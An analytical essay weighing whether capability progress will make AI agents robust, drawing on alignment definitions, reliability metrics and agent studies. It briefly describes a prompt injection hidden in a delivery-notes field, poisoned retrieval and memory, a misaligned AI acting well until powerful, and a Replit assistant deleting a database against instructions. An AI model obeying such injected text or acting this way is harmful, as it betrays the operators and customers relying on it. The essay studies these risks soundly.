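# Will ordinary AI progress make AI systems robust? The case for leaving competence failures to capability research

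## Intent alignment and capability robustness

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want from them. Robustness is the related machine learning problem of building systems that work well in testing and keep working when their surroundings change or someone tries to break them. Wrong aims and mistakes may call for different research, although people harmed by an AI system may not much care which was responsible. Some safety researchers expect ordinary capability progress (the larger models, better training and product engineering that companies pursue for profit anyway) to fix most mistakes, which would let safety researchers concentrate on aims. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "aim", "mistake" and "capable" mean.

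In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition is the usual starting point. Christiano later called the property intent alignment, for instance in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The stereotypical bad case in that interview was a system that wants a future with many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

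Christiano compared an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the side effect but not realise that the employer would mind. Christiano also includes a much larger mistake, in which an aligned AI tries to build another aligned AI and builds an unaligned one. These errors don't make the assistant any less aligned, and teaching the assistant more would make them better at the job without making them more aligned. Such errors are competence failures, meaning harmful or unwanted results from a system that was trying to do the right thing but lacked the knowledge or skill.

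Under this definition, an aligned assistant can be wrong about what their employer wants. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they believe the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask first by guessing how much the choice matters, how sure they already are and how annoying the question would be, and they can get those guesses wrong too.

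Christiano conceded that all this is imprecise, and "trying" is one of the imprecise terms. A system may not be trying to do what its training optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be odd to say most people are trying to maximise that.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a scheme in 2020 based on behaviour instead of motives. Its central term, "behavioral objective", comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). It means the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise or, more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would explain a record of behaviour.) Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a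 bottle cap. The concept becomes useful when a system's actions are consistent enough to steer the world in some direction.

With that term in hand, Hubinger defines the two halves of the scheme:

- A system is intent aligned if the best possible pursuit of its behavioral objective would include no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- A system is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective even in deployment, on inputs unlike those of its training.

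A system with both intent alignment and capability robustness should have what Hubinger calls impact alignment, meaning that it does not take actions people would judge bad. A system might also behave acceptably without having both properties. The definition includes the phrase "best possible pursuit" to set mistakes aside. It also addresses a worry raised by a reader of the post, that a weak robot with the objective of winning at chess just plays good moves, while a stronger one with the same objective might work out how to drug its opponent's tea.

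Christiano's and Hubinger's versions of intent alignment differ slightly. For Christiano, the assistant is aligned regardless of how much of its behaviour we observe, but for Hubinger, the answer depends on how much of that behaviour we use to infer its objective. Someone who watched only that one trip to the shop would infer "buy apples", while someone who also watched what happened after the employer complained would infer "buy what the employer wants".

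### What "more capable" can mean

Suppose a company puts an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) in charge of its customer database. Staff write to it in plain English, and it runs queries, takes the nightly backup, alters tables and deletes records on request. Assume the agent is intent aligned. The developer then releases a new version and describes it as more capable.

The developer most likely means that the new version has higher average accuracy because it got more of the same few hundred test requests right than the old one did. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that mean success rate is the dominant way to evaluate agents, and they object to how much it hides. An unintended DELETE command that wipes a table counts as one failure, the same as a query that returns its results in the wrong order. The average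 also doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails at one kind of request, which staff could learn not to give it, from an agent that fails just as often but at random.

The developer might instead mean that the new version copes better with distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, the company might move to a new database product that returns columns in a different order or formats dates differently, while the agent's job stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under ordinary ones, with a cap at 1. An agent that handles 90% of requests before the move and 72% after it scores 0.8. A less accurate agent that handles 50% both before and after scores 1, so a new version can gain accuracy while losing robustness. Better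 results on familiar inputs are not enough to predict how a system will do on unfamiliar ones. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and then generalise differently.

Resistance to adversarial inputs is a separate property. An adversarial input is one that a person or an optimisation process chooses because it makes a system fail. For example, a stranger could sign up as a customer and type into the delivery-notes field an instruction to send the whole customer table to an outside address. When the agent next reads that row, it may obey the instruction as though an engineer had written it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe related attacks in which attackers poison the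 documents that an agent retrieves, or plant entries in its memory that steer its later actions. Such inputs may be extremely rare in ordinary traffic, but an attacker needs to find only one that works and can then send it again. Rabanser and colleagues test only natural variation and accidental faults, so a high robustness score on their tests would be little evidence that the company's agent could resist an attack through the delivery notes.

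Another property is consistency, which means getting the same result when the same task is run repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues run every task several times, take the share of runs *p* in which the agent succeeds, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average that over all the tasks. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds in half the runs and 1 if it always succeeds. A task on which it always fails also scores 1, because the score is meant to measure repeatability separately from success.

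Two database agents can have the same average accuracy of 80% but differ in consistency. If one completes 80 out of 100 kinds of request every time and always fails the other 20, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every request, its consistency is (0.6)², or 0.36. Staff can plan around the first agent. With the second, even a request that succeeded yesterday has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times in a row. The problem is worse for routine jobs. If each nightly backup has a 99% chance of success and the nights are independent, the chance of a full year without a missed backup is under 3%.

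Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. If the agent is well calibrated, about 95% of the table changes it calls reversible with 95% confidence should turn out to be reversible. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting tasks into bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and subtracting the weighted average gap from 1. Good calibration does not prevent errors, but it helps staff decide which actions to check, and it gives Christiano's well-meaning assistant some basis for deciding when to ask. However, an agent that reports 90% confidence in everything and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives no hint about which tenth of its work to inspect. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether successes get higher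 confidence than failures.

### Where the scheme is loose

A reviewer of Hubinger's post asked what "performs well" means on inputs unlike those in training, and under what assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning show, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a 1 in a column named "active" would mean in most databases that the account is open, but some company could use it to mean that a closure is under way. An agent that tended to guess right at that company would guess wrong nearly everywhere else. No agent can perform well on every database that somebody could construct, so the definition of capability robustness needs to limit which databases count. The reviewer guessed that Hubinger had in mind an agent that keeps learning while in use, or one that notices when it can't handle an input and fails gracefully.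 The second kind would leave the "active" column alone until an engineer explained it, which would make something like calibration part of capability robustness.

Reliability engineers have a practical way to set the limit. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an "operational envelope": the intended users, the input distributions, the assumptions about tools, and the drift and adversarial conditions that the operator expects. The company could write down which tables the agent may touch, which database versions it will meet, who may send it requests and which fields contain text from strangers. A tester can then check whether the agent performs well inside that envelope. But the claim doesn't apply outside it, and the evidence becomes outdated when the model or its tools change.

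That seems a reasonable trade-off for a database, but it is harder to see who could write the envelope for an AI system that does research nobody has done before. The reviewer's example was an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, which is much like the largest mistake on Christiano's list. The reviewer could not say in what sense such a researcher lacks capability robustness.

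Hubinger's scheme further divides intent alignment into parts. One is objective robustness, which roughly means that the system's behavioral objective still agrees with its training objective when conditions change. In the Alignment Newsletter in November 2020, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he expected no clear divide between robustness of objectives and robustness of capabilities. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity.

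The distinction is fairly clear in toy cases. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then encounters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it wanders aimlessly, its capabilities have failed to generalise. If it navigates expertly to a red object, its capabilities have generalised but its objective has not.

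Suppose the database agent is told to delete the records of customers who have left. In its training examples, those customers were always flagged "inactive". The company later starts to flag seasonal customers as inactive over the winter, and the agent deletes their records too. It may have had the right aim and a bad test for who has left, or it may have had the wrong aim, "delete whatever carries the flag", and pursued it flawlessly. The log of deletions fits both explanations. A later version with more training data might also check the date of the last purchase and so delete fewer records by mistake, but it would be hard to say whether its aim or its skill had improved. This example is not Shah's, but it is the kind of case in which smooth improvement would make the two hard to tell apart.

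Real incidents can be just as ambiguous. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. We can't tell from the deletion alone whether the assistant lost track of the instructions, misjudged what a command would do, or gave the instructions too little weight.

*2-D Robustness*, a 2019 note by Vladimir Mikulik, treats capability and alignment as separate axes of robustness but acknowledges that neither has an obvious measure yet. Readers argued over the same problem in response to the note. Behaviour alone does not show which goal and what level of skill produced it, since a clumsy planner with one goal and a perfect planner with a slightly different goal can act identically. One reader replied that people usually have more than behaviour to go on, because they can reword a prompt or retrain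 a system a little and see what changes. For example, the company could tell its agent that seasonal customers count as current. If the deletions stop, the agent was probably missing a fact. If the agent can list the seasonal customers correctly when asked, and deletes them anyway, its aim looks wrong. Shah had welcomed Christiano's separation of motivation from competence in 2018, so the later doubt is probably less about the distinction itself than about whether trained networks' failures will fall clearly on one side of it.

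After tests like these, developers can still use Hubinger's scheme to sort many failures and decide whether to supply knowledge and skill or to change what the system pursues. The scheme also makes clear that anyone who expects ordinary capability progress to deal with competence failures must show that more capable systems will be robust to distribution shift, resistant to attack and consistent, as well as more accurate on average. They must also specify the range of conditions over which this will hold.

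## The argument and its four premises

People have argued for leaving competence failures to ordinary capability progress in forum comments, in talks and in one long paper from Google DeepMind, usually a piece at a time. The pieces fit together as four premises:

1. Errors: competence failures become rarer as general capability rises.
2. Incentives: developers will do the remaining work without prompting from safety researchers, because errors are visible and cost them money.
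3. Severity: the errors left in a well-motivated system are small, recoverable or containable.
4. Timing: systems become competent enough before people trust them with decisions in which one error would be catastrophic.

If all four hold, safety researchers should concentrate on motivation, meaning what AI systems are trying to do.

Suppose the database agent is trying to do its job but sometimes deletes the wrong records. If the argument is right, next year's version will make this mistake less often. The developer will find many of the remaining errors because customers will complain about missing records. If the agent still deletes a table, staff can restore last night's backup. By the time anyone lets such an agent run a system that has no backup, the agent will be reliable enough to run it. An agent trying to destroy the company's data would be harder to deal with, since it might behave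 perfectly until it also had access to the backups.

The premises can partly substitute for one another. If staff could reverse every error, it would hardly matter how soon errors became rare. The damage errors could do would also hardly matter if they almost disappeared before anyone deployed the agent. Few people expect that, though, so the argument depends heavily on how severe errors are and how soon they become rare.

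### A strong claim and a comparative claim

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. The strong claim is that ordinary AI progress will make systems robust, so safety researchers don't need to work on robustness. The comparative claim is that an extra safety researcher does more good working on motivation than on competence. The comparative claim can be true even if the strong claim is false.

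Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe from badly motivated AI is 5% and the chance of one from honest mistakes is 1%. A research team that could remove a hundredth of the risk from bad motives would lower the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. To do as much good by working on mistakes, the team would have to remove a twentieth of the risk from mistakes. That may be difficult if thousands of engineers have already done the easy work. In that case, the team should work on motivation, even though a 1% chance of catastrophe from mistakes would still be a serious problem.

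The calculation could also give the opposite result. If nearly all of those engineers are working on average accuracy and only a handful on resistance to attack, a team of specialists might remove a twentieth of the risk from mistakes quite quickly. The comparative claim therefore depends on who is already working on which kind of robustness, which we can't learn by counting everyone who works on "capabilities".

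The strong claim depends on all four premises. If errors persist and developers don't fix them, AI systems won't become robust on their own. If robustness comes too late, or if the few remaining errors are disastrous, then somebody should have worked on it sooner. The comparative claim can hold even if errors fall slowly or developers fix only some of them. It depends mainly on mistakes being less dangerous than bad motives, and on enough other people already working to reduce mistakes.

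The argument must also assume, beyond its four premises, that companies won't fix bad motives in the ordinary course of business too. An AI system that cheats its users is also bad for sales. Rohin Shah has long been fairly optimistic about this. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports that he has more faith than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in AI researchers fixing problems as they come up, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. If that kind of optimism is right about both competence failures and bad motives, it gives a safety researcher no reason to prefer working on one over the other.

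Bad motives may be harder to detect than a lack of competence. Shah now leads work at Google DeepMind on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he still expected people to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. But he added that a misaligned AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, so safety techniques would have to keep working past the point where anyone could safely test them. A well-meaning system has no such reason to behave better in tests than in use, though testers can still miss its mistakes if they never try the conditions that produce them.

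### How Shah, Christiano and Koch ranked the problems

The severity premise goes back at least to Shah's 2018 comment on Christiano's definition of alignment. Shah compared two ways to divide the problem of building AI that does what people want. In the first, researchers define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get a system to produce it. In the second, they get a system to try to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

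Shah thought the definition approach was fragile, because a system that optimises hard for a slightly wrong definition can produce very bad outcomes, a problem researchers call Goodhart's law. He expected the motivation approach to fail more gradually, because "incompetence probably leads to small problems, not big ones". A system that was trying to help could make mistakes, but it seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for an exception that Christiano had already listed, in which the system builds an unaligned successor.

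In the discussion that followed, Shah suggested why the mistakes would stay small. A well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their own values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. A year later, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), an overview of the field, Shah wrote that well-motivated systems would "hopefully" check with people before taking unusual irreversible actions, which would make the robustness and reliability of their capabilities less important. He did not extend this to the motivation itself, which might still need techniques like verification and adversarial training to make it robust.

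This explanation of severity relies on the system being good at spotting when to stop and ask. The database agent can ask before an irreversible deletion only if it recognises that the deletion is irreversible. That may depend on whether last night's backup worked, and the agent may wrongly believe that it did. A system with this skill could be poor at many other things and still be safe, but the skill would have to develop early, and nothing in Shah's comments shows that it will.

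Shah also conceded that some tasks don't leave time to learn. The researcher Wei Dai had objected that the line between urgent and non-urgent problems doesn't match the line between motivation and competence. One example was defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs. Shah answered that he was less optimistic about this task, because a system would probably need to be very competent at it and couldn't learn slowly, but he considered the problem further away and so less urgent. He said he would support using the distinction without the urgency ranking, though he suspected it was already too late to separate them.

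In his original post, Christiano preferred his narrow definition of alignment partly because a broader one would include many subproblems that he thought were "much less urgent" and likely to need totally different techniques. In the discussion with Dai, he said he shouldn't have written this, because it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. He kept the distinction, but said it wasn't obvious to him that alignment was a higher priority than the problems Dai had raised, or than other aspects of safety. It would therefore be a mistake to cite his definition as an endorsement of even the comparative claim.

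His 2019 overview does suggest something like the incentives premise. It divides the task of making AI go well into making AI aligned, making it competent and coping with its impacts. Shah noticed that an "alignment tax", meaning the extra technical burden of safety, appears under alignment but not under competence. That placement makes sense if companies will pay for competence whether or not they care about safety. The online abstract of Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) similarly says that competence might improve with time, while alignment would probably remain a challenge even for more sophisticated systems. An AI system wrote that abstract, so it is weak evidence of how strongly Christiano made the point.

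In 2020, Jack Koch adapted Christiano's overview into a larger map of the field and stated the comparative claim more directly. Koch called competence necessary for AI to go as well as possible, but said it was generally not the most "differentially useful" area to work on, because the vast majority of AI research already aimed to increase capabilities. Koch also shared the hope behind the severity premise, that a system trying to do the right thing might need only limited competence to avoid a catastrophe.

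Koch also cautioned that weak AI systems pose no existential threat, so making systems more competent can increase the danger if their motives are bad. This would be a reason against working on competence even if nobody else were doing it. The danger is clear enough for general capability, but less clear for a narrow improvement that makes the database agent ignore instructions in a delivery note. Koch's point about crowding may not apply to robustness either, because a field can have many people raising average accuracy and very few working on robustness. Koch placed capability robustness under competence, but acknowledged that it was arguably necessary for solving the alignment problem in full.

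These are all versions of the comparative claim, or parts of one. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay from the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, describes a view closer to the strong claim. This view, common in AI safety circles, is that malfunctions "will largely resolve themselves as we get more competent AI systems". The essay still calls for caution in deploying systems while they make these mistakes, and it allows that a malfunction could cause a global catastrophe in specific contexts, such as military decision-making. Its main subject is what could still go wrong after people have solved alignment, so it gives no evidence that malfunctions resolve themselves.

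### Why Google DeepMind set mistakes aside

The fullest institutional version of the argument comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm, by which they mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. It focuses on misuse, in which a user intends harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They leave out structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and they also leave out mistakes. (Google DeepMind (2025) called the mistakes "accidents" in its announcement of the paper.)

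An AI system makes a mistake when a short series of its outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that those outputs would have bad effects its developer did not want. For example, an agent running a power grid might not know that a transmission line is due for maintenance. It overloads the line, the line burns out, and people lose power.

"Know" has an unusually broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues ask whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic, meaning the system could in principle have predicted it, or extrinsic, meaning it lay in the outside world. A system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. But if a system rejects loan applicants because it has learned a statistical bias against a minority group, Shah and colleagues call that misalignment, even if the system could never put the bias into words.

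This makes Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes narrower than competence failures in general. If nothing available to the database agent shows that its seasonal customers will be back, deleting their records is a mistake. But if the agent deletes them because it has learned to trust the "inactive" flag over purchase dates it can read, the reason lies in the agent and its training, and Shah and colleagues would probably call the deletion misalignment, even if the agent was trying to help. So when they set mistakes aside, they do not leave every failure of a well-meaning system to capability research.

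Their main reason for the decision is that mistakes involve no adversary. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, should therefore work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Where someone might attack a system, they expect defences strong enough to stop the attacker to also stop accidents. Whether safety engineering works as well for AI as for people is an empirical question, which their paper addresses more by analogy than by testing the claim.

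Shah and colleagues admit that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because "severe harm" is such a high bar. The power cut in their example would probably not meet it. They also limit the paper to systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later. Their judgement therefore offers little reassurance about ordinary power cuts or far more capable systems.

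They list four ways to reduce the risk from mistakes:

- Improve the AI system's capabilities.
- Avoid deploying it where the stakes are extreme.
- Use a shield, which checks that each action is safe before the system carries it out.
- Deploy it in stages, starting with low-stakes settings and fixing problems before moving to riskier ones.

Only the first of these is ordinary capability progress. A shield is extra engineering. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that cooled data centres and had to stay within safe operating limits. Staged deployment, which they compare to the introduction of self-driving cars, also starts with systems that developers have already made highly robust, using techniques that the paper covers under misalignment. So they evidently don't expect ordinary capability progress to produce robustness on its own.

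Avoiding extreme stakes turns the timing premise from a prediction into a policy, because systems will be competent before people trust them with catastrophic decisions if people refuse to trust them any earlier. Shah and colleagues mention that the leaders of the US and China have affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Shah and colleagues also say that competitive pressure could lead militaries to deploy AI despite the risks, and a policy of waiting is least reliable where rivals fear falling behind.

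They find severe harm from mistakes most plausible in two settings, military use and scientific research. In research, an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. They give the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. If scientists had not already warned about the risks, an AI system might have created such organisms without understanding them. Avoiding the setting is harder in research than in military use, because nobody may know in advance which experiment is dangerous. Oversight might not help either, because even an overseer who knew everything the system knew would approve a compound whose destructive properties the system did not foresee.

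Shah and colleagues say that mistakes happen because a system lacks capabilities or information, so a major part of the solution is to make systems more capable. This follows when a system lacks capabilities, but less clearly when it lacks information. They note that medical staff often pass on key facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. A more intelligent system would have the same incomplete records, though it might be better at noticing the gap and knowing when to ask a nurse. The grid agent is in a similar position if nobody has written down that the line needs maintenance.

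Some mistakes could become worse as systems improve. Shah and colleagues expect the potential harm to increase significantly as AI systems act more in the world. They also say that a system that splits a problem into many nested parts can lose track of the overall goals and constraints while working on one part, and may then misuse the results when combining them. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough. A system that could handle only simple tasks would have fewer chances to fail this way.

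Their final reason is almost exactly the comparative claim. They argue that mistakes should not be a major focus because many people are already trying to make AI systems more capable, and because severe harm from mistakes seems significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They don't give a figure for how much less likely. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect catastrophic misalignment by default, though he found it plausible enough to justify a significant amount of effort. The lower someone's estimate of the risk from misalignment, the lower the risk from mistakes has to be for the comparison to favour work on motivation.

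### What would count against each premise

Higher average scores are weak evidence for the errors premise, since accuracy can rise while robustness or consistency falls. The premise would be doubtful if successive models became generally more capable but failed just as often on unfamiliar inputs, in repeated runs or under attack. Researchers could also test cases of missing information directly by withholding a fact that the database agent needs, such as the meaning of a new flag, and checking whether more capable versions ask about it more often before they delete anything. If they only guess more fluently, greater capability is not fixing that kind of mistake.

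The premise about incentives depends on what developers do once they know of a problem. Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies, or analyses of AI researchers, could change his mind about how the AI community would handle problems by default. He has also said that a likely crux is whether researchers solve a problem or apply a quick fix that stops working as systems grow. For example, a developer might block one malicious delivery note but leave the agent open to the same instruction in different words. If developers had known about a whole class of failures for years and still patched them one at a time, that would count against the premise. Failures that mostly harm people who aren't customers would also count against it, because the developer would have less reason to pay for a solution.

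The strongest evidence against the severity premise would be a case in which a well-motivated system caused large and irreversible damage despite ordinary precautions. Waiting for such a case is a bad way to test the premise, so near misses and experiments matter more. An experimenter could give agents both reversible and irreversible actions and measure how often they stop to ask before taking the irreversible ones. The absence of disasters so far supports the premise only weakly if people have kept AI systems away from decisions that could cause one.

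Evidence on timing has to compare when a system became reliable enough for a job with when somebody gave it the job. Military and scientific uses are the obvious places to look, since Shah and colleagues single them out. Another reason for doubt is their view that AI could plausibly speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to notice and react to new problems. Staged deployment needs time at each stage to find and fix errors, and a company in a hurry could cut the stages short even if capabilities were improving quickly.

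Evidence against a premise won't always count against the comparative claim. If robustness had stalled but bad motives were the greater danger, a researcher might still do more good by working on motivation. Better evidence against the comparative claim would be a neglected robustness problem on which a small team was making rapid progress, especially if research on motivation was crowded or stuck.

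## Whether errors shrink on unfamiliar inputs and repeated tasks

The errors premise should be easiest to defend where nobody is trying to make a system fail, such as when the company's database agent works through a long list of routine jobs with honest staff and untidy data. If newer versions made just as many mistakes there, the case for leaving competence failures to ordinary capability progress would be weak even without considering attackers. Newer systems do make fewer mistakes, often far fewer, but it is less clear that mistakes are falling fast enough, and evenly enough, for jobs that are unfamiliar, long or unattended.

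### Accuracy on the line

The classic evidence for the premise comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on pictures from the same source as the training data and on pictures from a different source. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the familiar pictures against its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

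The points fell close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and a later attempt to recreate it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. It accounted for 98.4% in a more realistic test, in which models learned from satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and then classified images from 2016 to 2018. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern neural networks. More training data or longer training usually moved a model along the line.

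This supports the errors premise, because it suggests that a developer who works only on familiar inputs will also improve performance on unfamiliar ones. If the database agent follows the same pattern, a version that handles more test requests correctly should also handle more requests correctly after the company moves to a new database product.

The line did not run along the diagonal, though, so models still did worse on shifted data. How much this matters depends on whether one compares accuracies or error rates. Miller and colleagues used a probit scale, which stretches out the distances near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 84% is one unit above 50%, and 99.87% is three units above it. Suppose that accuracy on shifted data is always half a unit lower than accuracy on familiar data. A model with 84% on familiar data then gets 69% on shifted data, while a model with 99.87% gets 99.4%. The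 gap is 15 percentage points for the weaker model and about half a point for the stronger one. But the weaker model makes about twice as many errors on shifted data as on familiar data, and the stronger one makes between four and five times as many. Someone who used the familiar error rate to predict the shifted one would therefore be wrong by a larger factor with the stronger model.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The most worrying one involved models that checked slides of breast tissue for tumours. The models were trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, which stained and photographed its tissue differently. Models that were right 95% of the time on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. The spread remained large even after averaging each model over ten training runs. Accuracy on familiar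 slides would therefore have been almost useless to the new hospital in choosing among these models.

Later researchers found cases in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed with several real datasets that the best models on shifted data sometimes have lower accuracy on familiar data. Researchers who pick models by familiar accuracy, as is common, will miss those models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause, which is the combination of wrong labels in the training data and many irrelevant features. A model can fit a mislabelled example by relying on the example's irrelevant details, which raises the model's accuracy on data of the same kind but lowers it when those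 details change.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the original line can be an artefact of pooling very different examples. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for shifted examples that the models most accurate on familiar data got wrong. After setting aside examples that were simply hard to classify, the researchers still found coherent groups of shifted examples on which higher accuracy on familiar data did not bring higher accuracy.

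The database agent's trouble with seasonal customers could come from relying on a flag that is usually right. If the "inactive" flag is right for 98% of customers, an agent that relies on it more heavily will do better on average, before and after almost any change to the database, but it will also delete seasonal customers more often. Average accuracy would rise, and only someone who looked at the seasonal customers separately would see the problem.

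The choice of tests may also have made the line more likely to appear. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, argues that many popular benchmarks are misspecified because they leave out the shifts that would turn a useful shortcut into a harmful one. So the line supports a claim about averages over the kinds of change that researchers happen to have tested. It gives much weaker support to the claim that every kind of error becomes rarer for every group of people.

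### Shopping agents on websites that steer them

Those studies mostly concern models that only label pictures. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse an online shop and buy something. The researchers built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents requests such as finding the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. For each request, exactly one product was best on everything the user had asked for.

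Every task came in two versions with the same products and true prices. In the matched control, the shop presented its products neutrally. In the other version, it used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, fees that appear late in the purchase, badges and claims of scarcity. Li and colleagues distinguish this from an attack because the shop is working as its owner intended and isn't designed to break the agent. Still, this shift differs from a new date format because the shop's owner has something to gain when the agent chooses badly.

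Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the control and 17.3% of the time when the shop steered them. Sponsored listings lowered that rate more than any other single technique.

But more capable models did much better. On 20 tasks in a general shop, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never or almost never bought the best product under steering. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6-Sol reason for longer, its score rose to 90.0%. It had scored 100% in the control even at low effort, so longer reasoning recovered about four-fifths of the loss from steering. GPT-5.5 reached 50.0% at medium effort and 48.3% at high effort.

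The gap had narrowed to ten points on these 20 tasks in a small shop, but it was as wide as ever in a larger shop that Li and colleagues built, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. There, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of control runs, which shows that it could solve the problem, but in none of the 50 runs with steering. In all 50 it stopped at the first page and bought something acceptable. Without this result, it would be reasonable to expect the remaining ten-point gap to disappear within a model generation or two.

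Some follow-up experiments help explain the failures. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot, the agent looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it 48 times, up from none. Prominence therefore affected the agent's judgement as well as what it saw. In another experiment, they changed only the order in which the user mentioned two preferences for a laptop, low weight and long battery life. Among the laptops it had inspected, the agent usually bought the one that was best on whichever preference came first, and said, incorrectly, that the user had prioritised it. It is hard to say whether this was a slip in reading or a slight change in what the agent was pursuing.

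Li and colleagues then wrote a set of procedures that made the agent establish exactly what was requested before browsing and check its decision before paying. With these, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 0% to 80% in the large shop. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4.2% in the smaller shop with the same procedures, and 22.9% after extra training on examples of how to follow them. The fix therefore needed a capable model, but the capable model had failed without the procedures. Product engineers could well write such procedures for commercial reasons, which would make them part of ordinary capability progress, but someone would still have to notice the problem and work on it directly.

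### Two years of agents at Princeton

CAVEAT follows several generations of models on one kind of task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether reliability in general had kept up with accuracy, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which an agent talks to a customer and may change a booking or issue a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

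They ran each task five times and also tried it with five rewordings of the instructions. They made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. From all this they computed twelve metrics:

- Four metrics for consistency cover whether the agent gets the same result, uses the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order and spends similar amounts of time and money.
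- Three metrics for robustness cover tool failures, changes to the environment and rewording.
- Three metrics for predictability cover calibration, discrimination and a score that combines the two.
- Two metrics for safety cover how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out, because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

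Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make it easier to behave consistently, though they do not rule out other explanations. The final version of their study added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

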